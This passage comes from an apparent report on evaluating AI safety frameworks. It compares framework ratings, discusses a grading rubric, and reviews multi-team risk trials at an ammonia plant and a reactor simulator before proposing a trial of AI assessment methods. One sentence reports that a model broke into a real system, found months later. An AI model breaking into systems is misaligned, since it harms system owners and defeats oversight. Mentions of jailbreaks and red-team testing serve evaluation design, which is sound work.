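Other raters ranked some of the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the commitments in each framework, whereas AI Lab Watch also considered evidence such as safety research. The two rankings measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the totals would think they did.

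Equal scores can also hide differences. Anthropic and xAI both scored 21% for risk analysis. A comparison sheet by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, describes their thresholds side by side without scoring them. Anthropic's thresholds mostly described dangerous abilities and had no clear link to particular test results, but crossing one required stronger safeguards. xAI set numerical thresholds. Its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. But xAI didn't connect these numbers to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. A company writing its own policy would learn more from these descriptions than from the scores.

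*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a simpler system, with grades from A to F on seven criteria, such as credibility, feasibility and external scrutiny. It recommends against giving an overall grade, partly because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. For example, if a framework got an F for both credibility and robustness, nobody would have good reason to believe that it kept people safe. But if it got an A on the other five criteria, it would still average about 3.6, between a B and a C, with an A worth 5 points and an F worth none.

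The rubric's suggestion for those who still want a total is to multiply the weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying stops a good score in one area from making up for a terrible one in another. But the weights would not affect the ranking, because they would multiply every framework's total by the same number. Giving one area more influence would require raising its score to a higher power.

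The rubric's suggestions for collecting grades are more useful. One is to survey experts, preferably more than 20 independent ones, and report the average and spread for each criterion. Another is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasons, discuss them and then grade again. CARMA could collect grades for its table in either way with modest effort. If 18 of 20 experts rated safety cases low for robustness, readers could put some trust in the rating, though the experts could all be making the same mistake. If the experts split evenly between low, medium and high, that split would be more informative than any single grade.

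### Seven teams assess one chemical plant

We learn more about a method by watching people use it than by asking experts what they think of it. Safety engineers have run trials in which separate teams assess the same plant, and the results suggest that the method alone does not determine the answer.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports one of the best side-by-side comparisons of risk analyses. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage site. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to load and unload ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. They then worked separately, each with its own methods, and all seven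 assessed the same 11 accident scenarios.

All the teams identified the most important hazards, but their estimates differed enormously. The table compares the highest and lowest estimates for some of the accidents.

| Accident | Lowest estimate, per year | Highest estimate, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated 10-inch pipe breaks | 0.0000008 | 0.0000046 | 6 |
| Refrigerated storage tank ruptures | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 100 |
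| Ship's tank ruptures | 0.00000023 | 0.000057 | 248 |
| Truck comes loose from its loading arm, or the arm breaks | 0.00000015 | 0.0021 | 14,000 |

For the truck, one team expected an accident about every 480 years and another about every 6.7 million years. Estimates of the consequences varied too. If a ship's tank ruptured, the ammonia would fall to a particular dangerous concentration 65 metres away by one estimate and 10 kilometres away by another.

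Many of the differences came from ordinary choices. Teams included anywhere from 10 to 1,000 metres of one feed pipe in their calculations. Only some allowed for equipment that was in use part of the time. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about what words such as "likely" and "catastrophic" meant, much as readers might disagree about Anthropic's "very low".

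The teams agreed much more closely on the order of the risks. Six used probabilistic methods, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely of the shared accidents. Four of the six ranked the failure of a ship's loading arm among the most likely.

The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely to fail and the ship's loading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers ignores their strength, so two unreliable alarms count for more than one very strong tank wall.

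The choice of method therefore greatly affected how the risks were ranked, and the numbers varied widely even among teams with similar methods. This supports CARMA's low rating of PRA for objectivity. It is also a reason to trust a PRA's ranking of hazards more than its probabilities. AI assessors should expect at least as much disagreement, since the ammonia teams had decades of data on pipes and valves.

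Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which the error range each team gave for its own estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An AI developer that publishes one team's estimate with error bars may be understating the uncertainty in the same way. A second team working separately would probably reveal more of it.

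An exercise like this can't easily separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. Another European exercise, described by CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, was designed to separate them. One team would run a risk analysis program in both a fast and a detailed mode, and the Dutch environment ministry would run the fast mode on its own. Comparing the two fast runs would show the effect of changing the team, and comparing the first team's two runs would show the effect of changing the method.

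### Predictions checked against what happened

The ammonia trial couldn't show which team was right, because checking how often a loading arm breaks would have taken centuries. Some parts of an estimate are easier to check, such as how escaping ammonia spreads. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes a later exercise in which 21 groups modelled this spread, and the organisers assessed the models against measurements from real releases in field trials.

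Researchers in the nuclear industry went further and tested predictions of human behaviour. In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts estimate the chance that operators will make a serious mistake during an accident. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2014, compared such predictions with the performance of 14 licensed crews in a full-scale reactor simulator in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would handle 15 tasks, some deliberately difficult. The crews didn't know in advance what would happen, the analysts didn't see the results, and the reviewers of the predictions learned how the crews had done only afterwards.

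In one simple scenario, all 14 crews found and isolated a leaking steam generator. When the organisers also disabled some of the radiation readings, seven crews failed. The chance of failure in the harder version was therefore around 50%, and a good method should have rated failure much more likely there than in the simple version.

Many of the analyses did badly on this kind of test. Some gave low probabilities of failure for the hardest tasks, and many put the tasks in the wrong order. Several analysts correctly identified what would make a task difficult but didn't allow for it in their numbers. No method consistently beat the others or was consistently cautious. The NRC warned against assuming, as regulators sometimes do, that a simple method will at least err on the side of safety.

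Methods that had analysts describe how a crew might fail gave more detailed and often accurate accounts of what went wrong, but their probabilities were not necessarily better. A rating system for these methods would need to rate the explanations and the probabilities separately, whereas CARMA's "good proxy to safety" combines them.

Nearly every method in that study had only one team, so a poor result could have been the analysts' fault rather than the method's. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, had several teams apply each of four methods. Teams using the same method still formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers, estimated different times for the same task and rated the same difficulties differently. Forester and colleagues could use these differences to identify where a method's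 instructions left too much to the analyst, so that its designers could fix them.

Comparisons without an agreed outcome are much weaker. In a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari compared system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions, with three older methods of finding hazards. In some systems, STPA found faults that the older methods had missed. That is a good reason to try it, but a fair comparison would also count the faults that the older methods found and STPA missed.

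### A fair trial for AI

A trial of AI assessment methods could give 12 similarly experienced teams the same model, documents, evaluation results and number of working hours. The organisers would randomly assign three teams to write a safety case, three to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, three to combine the two methods, and three to discuss the evidence however they normally do. Having three teams for each approach would give a rough idea of how much the results depend on the people, and comparing the other groups with the last would show whether a formal method adds anything.

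Each team would then answer the same questions and submit its answers to the organisers before the model's release. The questions would need to be precise enough for an independent panel to settle without knowing who predicted what. For example, "Will at least three confirmed ransomware attacks within a year use code written by this model?" would qualify, but "Will criminals misuse the model?" is too vague.

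The organisers could score each prediction with the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one team gives the ransomware attacks a 20% chance and another gives them 60%. If the attacks happen, the first team scores 0.64 and the second 0.16. If they don't, the scores are 0.04 and 0.36. One event proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but the average score over many questions is better for teams whose probabilities match how often the events occur.

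Counting real incidents can make a good warning look like a false alarm, because a developer that learns of a danger ought to fix it, and the predicted incident may then never happen. The organisers could have independent engineers check whether each reported hazard was real before the developer fixed it. Some incidents also stay hidden for a long time. For example, Anthropic found in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. The panel would have to keep the count open and correct the scores later.

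It is even harder to compare methods on rare events. Suppose one method gives each of 20 unrelated incidents a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. The chance that none happens is 82% if the first method is right and 36% if the second is, so seeing none would be only weak evidence for the first. With 100 incidents, the chances would be 37% and less than 1%. The trial would therefore need many questions about fairly common events, such as successful jailbreaks, filter failures and accounts suspended for misuse. Even then, predicting common incidents well wouldn't prove that a method can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

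A simulated release could produce results sooner and more safely, as the reactor simulator did. Each team could predict how many of 50 skilled testers would get harmless stand-ins for attack code from the model, and the organisers could then hire the testers to try for a month. The organisers could also plant faults, such as a service on which the filter never runs, and count how many each team found. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but the organisers would know how many there were.

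This design suits methods that estimate risk, but audits and RSPs have other purposes and would need different tests. The organisers could ask several auditors to examine the same company records, with known errors added, and count the errors each auditor found and the false accusations each made. For an RSP, they could give ten people the same policy and test results, and ask what the policy required the company to do. If six said the company had to delay a release and four said it didn't, the policy would be a poor guide however well it scored on other criteria.

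The organisers should also record each team's hours and expenses to supply the missing information on cost and speed. The ammonia project took three years, and in that time developers would replace any AI model under study several times. The results would still be useful because they would be about the methods, which last longer than the models.
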